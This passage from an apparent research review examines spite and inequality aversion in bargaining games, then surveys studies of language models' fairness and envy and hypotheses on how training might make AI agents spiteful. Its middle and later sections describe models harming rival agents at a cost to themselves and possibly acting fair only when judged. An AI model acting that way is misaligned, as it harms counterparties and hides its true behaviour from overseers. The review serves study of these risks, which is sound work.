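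Sellers' decisions also depended on what the buyer knew. When the seller's cost was 30 and the seller did not know the buyer's value, sellers were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer did not know the cost, probably because such a buyer may have thought the offer was fair. In the extended model, that possibility lowers q but does not change α or θ.

Most of these results can be explained without a change in preferences. But when Huang and colleagues paid sellers to guess where low offers had come from, the sellers overestimated the chance that the buyer had a low value. The researchers suggest that sellers who dislike unfairness may prefer to believe they were treated fairly. If so, preferences influence beliefs, and an observer cannot estimate one while holding the other fixed.

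A proposer could make refusals easier to interpret by revealing the size of the pie, but doing so reduces the proposer's share. Buyers received 55% of the possible gains when only they knew both numbers and 49% when sellers knew them too.

### Larger sums

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the size of the pie does not matter once both sides know it. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand multiplies every utility by a thousand, so a responder who refuses 2 out of 10 also refuses 2,000 out of 10,000. Early experiments with higher stakes seemed to support this, since responders still refused some offers even with several months' wages at stake. But proposers in such experiments make few low offers, so there are few chances to see whether responders would refuse them.

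In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) designed an experiment in northeast India to elicit more low offers, using sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to refuse an offer of the same proportion, and at the largest stakes refusals approached zero.

This contradicts a constant α, but people's preferences need not have changed. If a responder's dislike of being behind equals the square root of the gap, an offer of 2 out of 10 is worth 2 − √6, or −0.4, so the responder refuses it. An offer of 2,000 out of 10,000 is worth 2,000 − √6,000, or about 1,923, so the same responder accepts it. An observer using the linear formula would conclude that α was above 1/3 in the first case and below it in the second. The Dutch estimates, in which dislike of being behind grew less than proportionally with the gap, also suggest a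 curve of this general kind.

A fixed wish to punish an insult would have a similar effect, because satisfying it costs more as the stakes rise. In either case, estimates from small sums will exaggerate how often a counterparty wrecks a large deal. Estimates from large deals can err in the other direction, since a party that accepts a poor deal worth millions may still harm the other side when doing so costs it very little.

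### Earned roles, observers and local norms

Laboratory proposers usually get their role by chance, so neither side has an obvious claim to more. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994), in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, let people earn the role by doing well in a quiz. Proposers who had earned it offered less, and responders did not refuse noticeably more often. Responders seem to have applied a different standard of fairness. A responder who thinks the proposer deserves 7 out of 10 may not feel behind with 3, so accepting 3 does not show that α + θ is below 0.75.

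In the same study, Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator game in which even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. About two thirds of dictators gave nothing, compared with 20% in an earlier dictator game that Blanco and colleagues cite. This compares different experiments, but it suggests that some generosity depends on the belief that somebody is watching. A β estimated with an audience may therefore be too high for a private setting. The joy-of-destruction experiments showed that concealment also leads people to do harm that fear of discovery had prevented.

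Differences between societies are larger. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich and colleagues, 2001) reports ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, a whaling community in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused, although many offers were low. By contrast, in the calibrated Fehr-Schmidt distribution, 70% of people would refuse anything below a quarter of the sum.

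Lower offers do not always lead to more refusals. When Roth and colleagues ran ultimatum games in four countries, proposers in Japan and Israel offered less than those in the United States and Yugoslavia, but disagreements were no more common. The researchers concluded that people in different places have different ideas of a reasonable offer, rather than different degrees of toughness. An observer who applies one country's standard in another may therefore misjudge which offers the responder finds insulting.

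Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers above half. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, refusing 60% of the sum requires a β above 3, far over the model's limit of 1. Henrich and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that accepting a large gift in those societies obliges the recipient to repay it whenever the giver chooses. People may have brought that expectation into the experiment, although nobody there could demand repayment.

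Such refusals also occur in Europe, perhaps for a different reason. Seven of the 61 people at Royal Holloway said they would refuse offers above some level higher than half. Blanco and colleagues note that these people could be almost certain nobody would make them such an offer, so their answer was unlikely to affect their earnings. The same may be true of the Dutch refusals of €7 out of €10. The same choice can therefore reflect local custom in one sample and carelessness in another.

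Of these changes, a switch to another society is the most likely to involve different preferences, because people raised with other norms may want different things. Even then, local beliefs about obligation and fairness may explain much of the difference in choices.

### Machines as opponents

In *How Automated Agents Treat Humans and Other Automated Agents* (2008), Katz and Kraus had computer science students play a board game with a partner that needed two of the student's chips to reach its goal and never gave any in return. Each player received 90% of the other's score as a bonus, so a student who handed over the chips gained points but finished behind the partner. Keeping the chips, like refusing a low offer, left both players worse off.

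Every student faced the same program, but 67% of those who knew it was a program handed over the chips, compared with 33% of those who believed it was a person. This result fits both envy and revenge, as do the lower refusal rates for computer offers in the ultimatum game.

The difference was no longer significant when other students wrote programs to play for them. About 57% of the programs written for machine opponents handed over the chips, as did 68% of those written for human opponents. Katz and Kraus suggest that these students had more time to think, or felt less anger because a program was negotiating for them. Students were still more likely to write a program that would break some agreements when the opponent was a machine (24%) than when it was a person (5%). A party's behaviour through an automated negotiator may therefore be a poor guide to how it bargains face to face.

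Later experiments with human and machine opponents have had conflicting results. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans. In a one-shot game by Ozkes and colleagues (2024), people hardly distinguished between human and machine opponents overall.

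Fu and colleagues ran their own experiment in Osaka with 78 participants, who bargained over 100 points in ten rounds. Players took turns making offers for up to three stages. At each new stage, the first proposer's points lost 40% of their value and the other player's lost 60%. One group bargained with people and a second with GPT-5.4, a language model whose points went to nobody. The third group also faced GPT-5.4, but the model's earnings could go to a person, because each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned against someone else.

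| Opponent | Average opening offer by humans | Offers below 50 that humans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4, points go to nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, points may go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered less to the machine than to humans, but this does not show that they cared less about it. They were also somewhat more likely to report testing how little the machine would accept. If concern for the recipient had been the main reason for the higher offers to humans, average offers should have recovered when a person could benefit, but they did not.

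The refusals in the second row matter most for detecting spite. The machine nearly always offered 40. A responder who refused could get at most 40 points in the next stage, even by demanding everything, so refusing brought no material gain. In a bargain between people, refusing 40% implies that α + θ is above 2. That inference would be wrong here, because no one would have received the other 60 points, so refusing hurt no one else. Yet people refused unequal offers from the machine about as often as those from humans. Habit, mistakes or a wish to reject unfair treatment on principle could explain this, as in the impunity game.

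Refusals fell from 14% to 2.4% when the machine's earnings could go to a person. If envy or unconditional spite had driven refusals, they should have risen, since refusing now deprived somebody of money. Participants seem to have been reluctant to hurt someone who had not made the offer, which suggests a w above zero for at least some people who were behind and unprovoked. But the payment rule may also explain the drop. Each participant's own pay could depend on how other people treated the AI agents, so anyone who considered what would happen if everybody refused had a reason to accept. Many participants also said the rule had not strongly affected their decisions.

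The contrast between the first and third rows is relevant to θ. In both, refusing can cost a person money, but only in the first did a person choose the unequal offer. The refusal rates of 15% and 2.4% are consistent with people punishing deliberate unfairness, although human proposers' offers varied more and some were much lower than 40. Participants who bargained with people also reported more anger and disappointment, and more of them said they had retaliated against unfair offers. In the last five rounds, they accepted unequal offers significantly less often than those who faced the machine whose points went to nobody.

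All these comparisons rest on small numbers. The third group refused unequal offers only three times, and the second group 18 times. Each group had 26 participants who played repeatedly, so a few people could account for many of the refusals.

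## Do models built for people describe artificial agents?

In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 points out of 100. If a person had made those offers, an economist might have attributed them to mild guilt or fear of a refusal. The software used to fit β to people's choices would also fit one to GPT-5.4's offers, because it needs only a list of choices. Whether that β predicts anything depends on whether a language model resembles a person in the ways the formula assumes.

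A language model first learns to predict text written by people. Its developers then train it further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, which makes it more helpful and polite. This training gives it no obvious use for the money an experimenter asks it to divide.

### What the formulas assume

The extended model, with its α, β and θ, can describe an artificial agent only if four things are true:

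- The agent ranks outcomes in a stable way. If its choices change when someone rewords the question without changing the payoffs, the fitted w describes the wording.
- The observer knows whose payoffs the agent compares. The formula needs an "own payoff", and an AI that negotiates for a company might treat the company's money as its own or have no payoff of its own at all.
- The observer can tell when the agent has been provoked. Otherwise nobody knows when q equals 1, and θ has no meaning.
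- The agent makes the kind of mistakes that the statistical model allows for. The logit model expects independent slips that become rarer as they become more costly.

Models built for people may also describe artificial agents. People's writing is full of bargains, grudges and opinions about fairness, so a system that imitates the writing might also imitate the preferences. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites two results that support this. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that language models divided budgets very consistently, sometimes more so than people. Guo (2023) found that language models offered fair shares in the ultimatum game and refused unfair ones.

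A model may be recalling an answer rather than expressing a preference. Cook and colleagues found signs in models' written reasoning that they drew on the economic literature when a task resembled a famous experiment. If a model refuses an offer of 2 out of 10 because people in published experiments did so, its refusal is evidence of those people's preferences rather than its own.

Models' choices also depend on details that should not matter. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites studies in which choices changed with the order of the options or how the model was asked. It also cites Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who report that outcomes models say they prefer can fail to work as incentives. If so, an observer cannot assume that a payoff in the prompt matters to the model the way money matters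 to a person.

### Whose money is it?

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six language models as proposers in the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. Depending on the prompt, the model either divided the money between itself and a responder or advised a person on what to offer. The responder was a person or another AI.

The table gives the average share offered, and how much it changed, in percentage points, when a person took one of the roles.

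| Model | Average share offered | Change when the model advises a person | Change when the responder is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10.2 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −1.1 | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | −12.8 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −71.6 | −1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +0.9 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −5.3 | +12.9 |

Llama 3.3 offered 44.1% on average, close to the human average of slightly over 40%, but its offers differed greatly depending on whom it was playing for. With $10 at stake and an AI as responder, the fitted offer was about 92% when the model played for itself and 20% when it advised a person. A proposer who could safely offer half will offer more only if its w when behind is above 0.5, which means an α below −0.5. The 20% offer is compatible with selfishness, or even with spite.

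The model may still be consistent. An agent with no use for money loses nothing by giving it away, and it may bargain harder when a person's money is at stake. To predict its next offer, an observer would then need to know whom it is acting for, and a w estimated in one role would not help in the other.

The changes in the last column may come from beliefs rather than preferences. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that some models offer people more because of what the models learned from human experiments. If DeepSeek expects people to refuse low offers and machines to accept them, it would offer people more even with a w of zero. GPT-5 mini's very low offers are also ambiguous, because selfish and spiteful proposers both make such offers when they expect the responder to accept.

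The size of the sum also affected the offers, although it has no effect in the Fehr-Schmidt model. Each tenfold increase lowered the offer by about 5 percentage points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for the larger Llama and 13 for the smaller one. It raised Gemma's offer by about 6 points and did not change GPT-5 mini's.

Araujo and Uhlig at first put each question to a model 100 times, then settled on 50 because the answers varied so little. A logit fit to the answers to one question would show almost no noise and give a very precise estimate. But most of the variation was between questions, so that estimate would be a poor guide to how the model would answer a differently worded question.

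### Equal splits that depend on the wording

In dictator games the recipient can't refuse, so the proposer's choice doesn't depend on beliefs about whether an offer will be accepted. Cook and colleagues studied ten open-weight models, although they used the two largest only in some exercises. Most models chose equal splits in dictator-style games. When the researchers fitted the Fehr-Schmidt model, they found a stronger aversion to inequality than is usual in experiments with people.

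A dictator who could keep everything but gives half has a β of at least 0.5, which means it dislikes being ahead rather than enjoying it. The split provides almost no information about α, the dislike of being behind, because a dictator who divides equally is never behind. An agent that always shares equally could therefore still have undetected envy or a taste for revenge.

The models' generosity also depended on how the task was presented. They kept more when Cook and colleagues disguised it, for example as a currency exchange. Their preferences may still be stable, since a person who sees no recipient has nobody to be fair to. Switching from the first to the third person also changed the models' choices, which is harder to explain.

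Cook and colleagues also made models more selfish with control vectors, which shift a model's internal activity in a direction linked to a concept. Instructing a model to play a character had less effect. They suggest that training for approval may explain some of the fairness, because models learn which answers people like. A model trained this way might share equally when its character seems to be under judgement and bargain hard otherwise.

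### Envy or an attempt to win

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models for envy. Each model chose among four pairs of scores for itself and another model, then had two chances to revise its choice. The researchers told it before the first chance whether it was ahead or behind, and before the second what the other model had chosen, though they had only assumed that choice. They ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs.

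In one set, option A gave the model 5 points and its peer 7, while option B gave them 4 and 2. Choosing B lowers the model's payoff by 1 point and the peer's by 5. An unconditionally spiteful agent would choose B if its w were below −0.25, and an envious one would if its α exceeded its β by more than 0.5. The choice therefore cannot distinguish envy from spite.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also interpret the choice of B inconsistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B, which the researchers treat as a sign of hidden competitiveness. Mistral Small also reliably chose B, giving fairness as its reason, and the researchers call it cooperative.

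The remaining two options kept the same 2-point lead as B but lowered both scores by equal amounts. No finite w makes that worthwhile. A second set of payoffs is more useful because the model can give up some of its own points to extend its lead.

| Option | Model's points | Peer's points | Model's lead | Best option if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | above −0.2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | between −2 and −0.2 |
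| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | between −3 and −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | below −3 |

According to Ramamoorthy and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick moved to options that hurt its peer badly, even when doing so lowered its own payoff. On these payoffs, that suggests a w below −2, which is about as hostile as Levine's spiteful type is towards an average stranger.

However, the prompt described the game as an evaluation and told the model whether it was winning. A model that interpreted its task as beating the other player would choose D for its 5-point lead, even if it had no wish to hurt anyone outside the contest. The extreme w would then reflect how the model interpreted the instructions.

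After learning of an aggressive move, Qwen3-30B gave up four points to lower its rival's score. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this envious and spiteful, but the timing fits revenge at least as well. To separate the motives, they would have needed to show the model the same payoffs after a harmless move.

The summary scores do not settle the question. One of them, meant to show how strongly a model favours itself, rises as the model gives up its own points. The study also used questionnaires designed for people, in which models rated their envy when another model outperformed them. Their average ratings ranged from about 4.7 to 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, yet the researchers report that models mostly deny such behaviour when asked directly. Because the answers depend so much on the question, they are weak evidence of a stable motive.

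### When a mistake looks like generosity

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and a purpose-built program in a trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players took turns proposing a swap, and either of the other two could accept it.

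The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, then reran them from the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about the other players' values after each decision and proposes the trade with the highest expected profit for itself. Each game had only one kind of player.

| Players | Share of the possible gains achieved | Typical proposals |
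|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they offer |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% | People swap roughly equal numbers; GPT-4o often gives more than it asks for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Often gives more than it asks for |

The Bayesian agent is a useful check on any method for detecting spite, because its preferences are known. Its w is exactly zero, but it made aggressive proposals that the others often refused, so an observer who took hard bargaining as a sign of spite would misjudge it.

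The language models made the opposite kind of proposal, sometimes at a loss to themselves. Suppose blue chips are worth $0.40 to a model, and it offers three of them for one green chip. It loses $0.70, while a recipient to whom blue chips are worth $0.60 gains $1.30. The proposer prefers this trade only if its w is above 0.35, so fitting w to this choice would indicate substantial altruism. But the model may have miscalculated, or learned that agreeable offers end conversations smoothly. Qian and colleagues consider a similar habit, acquired from training on cooperative dialogue, one possible cause.

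In the logit model, mistakes favour neither of two equally good options. A steady tendency to concede breaks that assumption. It could also hide spite, because a spiteful agent with that tendency would still make generous offers.

The experiment does not estimate social preferences. The researchers assigned the chip values and told players to maximise their own gains. Both language models date from May 2024, so their trading performance is weak evidence of how well current models trade.

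### One model in tests and in games

Abels and colleagues address two of these difficulties by estimating preferences and mistakes together and checking whether the results carry over to other situations. They used three open models of roughly 30 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each model played with a scripted partner for one to five rounds and chose a number from 0 to 10 in every round.

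- In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that cost the model money but benefited the partner.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, contributions below a threshold could trigger a loss for both players.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, it was the effort spent extracting from a shared stock, and heavy extraction reduced the return for both.

The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, so the model did not have to guess what the partner would do. Such guessing has complicated every attempt to infer motives from offers. But the disclosure also makes the games unlike most negotiations, where a party rarely knows how the other side will respond. None of the three games is a bargaining game, since no player makes an offer that another can refuse.

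The researchers drew 500 scenarios for each game and repeated 100 of them ten times. In their statistical model, an agent may err by undervaluing later rounds, looking only one round ahead, repeating its last action, choosing at random, or responding only loosely to differences in value. Leaving these errors out of the model worsened its predictions of new choices, which suggests that fitting preferences alone would misattribute some errors to preferences.

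### A formula that cannot express spite

The utility function also includes an environmental outcome. Without it, and after rescaling, the formula is

utility = (1 − g) × own payoff + g × partner's payoff − h × gap

Here g measures generosity and lies between 0 and 1, while h is positive for an agent that dislikes unequal payoffs and negative for one that likes them. The weight on the partner's payoff is therefore

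- w = g − h when behind
- w = g + h when ahead

These two weights add up to 2g, which cannot be negative. An agent that is hostile when behind must therefore be at least as benevolent when ahead as it is hostile when behind, and vice versa.

| Preferences | w when behind | w when ahead | Can the formula express them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Dislikes any gap equally | −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
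| Fehr-Schmidt, α = 1 and β = 0.25 | −1 | 0.25 | No |
| Zurich students averse to being behind | −0.44 | −0.15 | No |
| Unconditionally spiteful | −1 | −1 | No |

The formula therefore excludes unconditional spite and even the ordinary envy in the third row. It also has no θ, because it depends only on outcomes. If a model withheld contributions to punish its partner, the fit would have to account for this through generosity, inequality or error.

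The games could still produce spiteful choices. Suppose a partner in a one-round resource game puts in an effort of 8, the total break-even effort is 18 and the crowding rate is 0.2, both values that Abels and colleagues used. The model earns the most with an effort of 5, which gives it 15 tokens and its partner 18. If it raises its effort to 6, it loses 0.2 tokens and its partner loses 1.6. An agent that is behind would do this if its w were below −0.14.

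In some scenarios the model also started up to 30 tokens ahead, so it could do the same kind of harm without envy. Researchers could therefore look for spite in these data by fitting separate weights for being ahead and being behind, without forcing the sum of the two weights to be positive.

### Two different answers from the same models

For comparison, Abels and colleagues gave the models 15 preference tests, including Bruhin and colleagues' dictator choices and Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test. They fitted the same utility function to the combined results.

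When the models had no instructions about what to value, they appeared in the tests to give the other party's money about as much weight as their own, so g was around 0.5. In all three games, however, g was close to zero. The weight on inequality was near zero in both the tests and the games. The models also earned more for themselves in the games than the test results had predicted.

Poor planning cannot explain the whole difference, because the difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. A negotiator who tested such a model with dictator choices would expect it to favor joint gains, but might find that it bargains selfishly.

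The low g shows that the models had weak concern for their partners in these games, but it does not distinguish indifference from slight spite. The formula cannot give a value below zero, so an agent with a w slightly below zero in both positions would also get an estimate near zero.

The researchers next gave the models personas, which were instructions describing 24 different sets of priorities. The fitted preferences broadly matched these priorities. The average fitted g in the games was 0.05 for personas with no concern for the partner's payoff and 0.93 for personas concerned only with that payoff. When the instructions called for a pure love of inequality, the average inequality weight was −0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. Models were less accurate when they had to balance several priorities.

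A user can write a few sentences that make an agent prefer a wider lead, though the same agent would also prefer a wider gap when it is behind. People bring their own type to a bargain, but an artificial negotiator's type may depend partly on a prompt that its owner can rewrite before the next deal. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for AI agents that negotiated for them. The outcomes varied more than in negotiations between people, which suggests that the agents carried over differences between their users.

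### What carries over from one game to another

Abels and colleagues also used the fit from one game, unadjusted, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those for an agent that followed its persona's priorities perfectly. The transferred fits usually predicted the exact choice at least as well. They did slightly worse only when Qwen's fit moved to the resource dilemma and when Muse's moved from the resource dilemma to the public goods game. Fits from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best.

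This is better evidence for stable preferences than the answers to any single test. But the comparison is easy to win in some respects, because a perfect player gives almost no probability to any action except the best one and is penalized heavily whenever a model deviates. The transferred fits also include habits and errors, so some of their success could come from a tendency to choose erratically or repeat an action rather than from preferences.

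The correlations between games have a similar limitation. They compare personas, and each persona has the same instructions in every game. They show that a model told to be selfish tends to be selfish in every game, but not that two models without instructions have stable differences in character.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together does not guarantee separating them uniquely, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved in general. Abels and colleagues also used only one wording for each game and persona. Wording had a large effect in Cook and colleagues' study, so a second version of each prompt would be a demanding test.

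The evidence supports using such a fit to predict an artificial agent's choices in similar games, with the same instructions and a known partner, but not applying an α or w from a standard test to a negotiation. Neither Cook and colleagues' Fehr-Schmidt fit nor Abels and colleagues' formula includes the revenge parameter θ, so neither can predict what an artificial agent would do after an insult.

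### Four ways in which training might produce spite

Even if today's models show no clear spite, training might still create it. Macé and colleagues propose four hypotheses about how an AI system might acquire spiteful goals.

**Spite as a commitment device.** A spiteful agent can gain because others expect it to fight even at a loss to itself. In the earlier example with a pie of 10, B offered 3 to an A it knew to be selfish and 5 to an A it knew to be spiteful. Training that rewarded A only for its share would therefore favour the spiteful A.

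This depends on B's ability to tell a spiteful A from a selfish one. If B cannot, and offers everyone 3, a selfish A accepts 3 and a spiteful A fights for an expected 3. If B offers everyone 5, both types get 5. Spite brings no material advantage in either case. Macé and colleagues cite a similar result from evolutionary game theory, in which selection favours neither kind nor hostile concern for others' payoffs when nobody can observe preferences.

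They suggest that training on many games like Chicken could create pressure towards this kind of spite. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does better by swerving if the other will not. A driver who seems not to mind a crash therefore gets the other to swerve.

Some training rewards an agent for doing better than others. Harming a rival then raises the agent's reward directly, even if the rival never learns the agent's preferences. Because harm and success often go together in such training, the agent could become spiteful, valuing the harm itself.

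An agent that imitates people may learn spite from them. If a person retaliates even when doing so brings no benefit, a wish to retaliate may be the simplest way for the agent to reproduce that behaviour. Human negotiators also often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, so an agent that copies them may turn down deals that would help both sides.

Spite may come from faulty generalization, when an agent learns a useful rule but applies it where it does harm. For example, suppose that agents learn to cooperate but to punish any betrayal forever. Once they all do so, nobody betrays anyone during training, so the punishment never happens and its severity is never corrected. An agent may then use it after a trivial slight in the real world.

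These routes would affect the fitted parameters differently. Imitation should produce a θ that responds to roughly the same insults as a person's does. Faulty generalization could produce a large θ after acts that no person would find insulting. An observer using human standards would then set q to 0 and mistake the punishment for unconditional spite. A proxy for reward could make w negative without provocation.

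Macé and colleagues report no test of the routes and list developing such tests as future work. Cook, Abels, Ramamoorthy and their colleagues all studied models after training, so even a clearly spiteful choice would not have shown where the spite came from. Araujo and Uhlig suspect, but did not test, that training on human ratings caused the very generous offers in their experiment. If so, such training would work against spite.

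### An agent rewarded for beating others

An agent that maximises its own payoff minus the other's has a b of −1. No finite w corresponds to this, so the estimate of w would keep falling as more data were added. An agent rewarded only for finishing first, however, harms the other only when doing so changes who wins.

| Choice | Rewarded for own payoff | Rewarded for its lead | Rewarded for finishing first |
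|---|---|---|---|
| Has 6, other has 4, can pay 0.2 to destroy 1 | Does not pay | Pays | Does not pay |
| Has 4, other has 8, can pay 1 to destroy 3 | Does not pay | Pays | Does not pay |
| Has 5, other has 6, can pay 1 to destroy 3 | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |

The agent in the third column would look unconditionally spiteful. The one in the last column would look envious but erratic, because it attacks when narrowly behind but not when far behind. If later rounds could still change the result, it might also attack while ahead to protect its position.

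Whether such an agent is spiteful under Macé and colleagues' definition depends on why it harms others. If it does so only to get the reward, the harm is strategic. If training has made it want others to lose, it should keep harming them even when this no longer earns it anything. To test this, an experimenter could tell the agent that only its own payoff now counts, put it ahead of a partner that hasn't provoked it, and let it give up some of its own payoff to hurt that partner. The agent would also have to believe the new rule, because an agent that still expected to be ranked would keep attacking to raise its score.

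To test the route itself, developers could train two copies of a system on the same tasks, rewarding one for absolute performance and the other for relative performance, and then give both this choice. Macé and colleagues recommend absolute rewards to reduce spite, and the comparison would show whether they do.

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect them to last, since an advanced agent will usually try to preserve what it values. But the models that Cook and colleagues studied changed their choices when a task looked like a currency exchange. If advanced systems become more stable, a fitted w will be more useful to a counterparty, but any spite that training has produced will also be harder to remove.

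## Can hostility be detected while the bargaining is still going on?

The Zurich researchers had 117 choices from each student, in games designed to separate the motives. A negotiator may have two or three refusals from one counterparty, and every test offer puts money at risk. With so little evidence, the negotiator's conclusion depends heavily on what they believed beforehand.

### One refusal from one opponent

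Levine's population, which he fitted to ultimatum-game data, can serve as a starting belief. It is 20% spiteful, 52% a mildly hostile middle type and 28% altruists. When a proposer demands 7 out of 10, 35% of people refuse, namely all the spiteful ones and about 29% of the middle type. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who refuses is spiteful is

0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57

One refusal raises the probability that the responder is spiteful from 0.20 to 0.57. An acceptance lowers it to zero, because every spiteful responder in the model refuses.

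Mistakes weaken this evidence. Suppose everyone does the opposite of what they intend one time in ten. Then 90% of spiteful responders and 38% of all responders refuse, so the probability that a responder who refuses is spiteful is 0.18/0.38, or 0.47. The table also shows what happens after a demand of 6, which only spiteful responders mean to refuse.

| How often people err | Probability of spite after refusing a demand of 7 | After refusing a demand of 6 |
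|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 5% of the time | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the time | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 20% of the time | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Repeating the demand of 7 may not help. If people of the middle type decide afresh each time, a second refusal raises the probability that the counterparty is spiteful from 0.57 to 0.82 (ignoring mistakes). If the same 29% of them refuse every time, the probability stays at 0.57. The negotiator would learn more by lowering the demand to 6, which the middle type accepts even from a proposer it considers spiteful.

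The starting belief matters more than the error rate. Levine's 20% is high compared with later evidence, such as a sample of 92 Austrian students in which only one made choices that fitted spite. If 1% of people were spiteful and 35% still refused, a refusal would raise the probability of spite only to 3%, because nearly all refusals would come from people with some other motive.

A negotiator who tests for hostility with a greedy demand creates some of the hostility that the test finds. In Levine's model, people of the middle type would accept 3 out of 10 from a proposer of their own type, and they refuse only because a demand of 7 makes the proposer look spiteful. They account for 43% of the refusals.

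### Learning from earlier opponents

A negotiator could get a better starting belief from records of how other people have bargained. Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, built a computer negotiator that learned from such records. They used a game called Colored Trails, in which players need coloured tiles to cross a board. A player gets 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each unused tile, and loses 10 for each square short of the goal. One player proposes a single exchange of tiles, which the other accepts or refuses.

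Thirty-two people played 192 games. The researchers fitted a logit model to the responders' decisions, with four weights:

- the responder's own gain from the trade
- the two players' joint gain
- how far ahead of the proposer the responder would finish
- how much more than the proposer the responder would gain from the trade

The researchers described responders in almost opposite ways from the same decisions, depending on how many types of responder they assumed. When they assumed a single type, they described it as highly competitive and willing to hurt the proposer to do better, but when they allowed two types, they described both as partly altruistic.

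The fitted weights differ less than the descriptions of the responders imply. A higher score for the proposer increases the joint gain and reduces both of the responder's advantages, so its net weight in the one-type fit is 5.42 − 0.40 − 4.00 = 1.02, which suggests slight goodwill. In the two-type fit, the net weights are 0.06 and 1.18. These sums are rough because the researchers rescaled each measure separately, but they give little reason to call the responder in the one-type fit hostile and the two in the other fit kind.

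Gal and colleagues then tested the two-type model on ten new people, who believed they were always playing against a person. Four kinds of proposer faced the same 21 games.

| Proposer | Total reward | Offers accepted | Offers refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program using the learned model | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Program maximising the product of both sides' gains | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
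| Program assuming a selfish responder | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The learned model earned the most, although its lead over people was only weakly significant. In one game, the proposer would have had 75 points without a deal and the responder 150. The program that assumed selfishness proposed an exchange that would have given the proposer 180 and the responder 155, and the responder refused. By refusing, the responder gave up 5 points and deprived the proposer of 105, so a w just below −0.05 is enough to explain the choice. The learned model proposed 170 each, and the responder accepted.

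The program chose its offers by averaging over the types of opponent, without working out which type it was facing. Gal and colleagues treated every decision as independent, even when several came from the same person. A negotiator could also average over the types to find a good opening offer, but would still have to update their belief about this particular opponent's type as the opponent responds.

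People can do this kind of updating, though their own generosity can get in the way. Rojek-Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning rules of engagement for social exchange within and between groups*, asked 210 people which offers out of 20 they would accept if they started with different amounts of money. They usually wanted about half when they imagined starting with nothing, and accepted much less when they imagined starting with 10 or 20. The researchers used these answers to create three groups of responders. Another 420 people then made repeated offers to the groups, which they could tell apart only by a symbol.

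In the researchers' model, a proposer is unsure how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer, and revises this belief more when a response is more surprising. The participants' offers did move towards what each group would accept. But a proposer who dislikes inequality makes generous offers, which almost everyone accepts, and so gets little evidence about whether a lower offer would have worked. Similarly, everyone in Levine's population accepts an equal split, so seeing one accepted leaves the probability of spite at 0.20.

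As a test of this explanation, participants also made offers to computers that responded exactly as the people had. Participants offered more to people than to computers. Afterwards, they believed the most lenient group of people required higher offers than the computer group that responded identically.

The participants learned what each group would accept but not why. The same 210 people had supplied the answers for all three groups, so the most demanding group was the poorest rather than the most hostile. A proposer who took high demands as a sign of spite would have judged the same people most spiteful when they had the least money.

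### Inferring values from a series of choices

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis studied how people infer values rather than acceptance thresholds. In their games, one player chose between two pairs of payoffs and the other predicted the choice. Their model of the predictor starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every choice.

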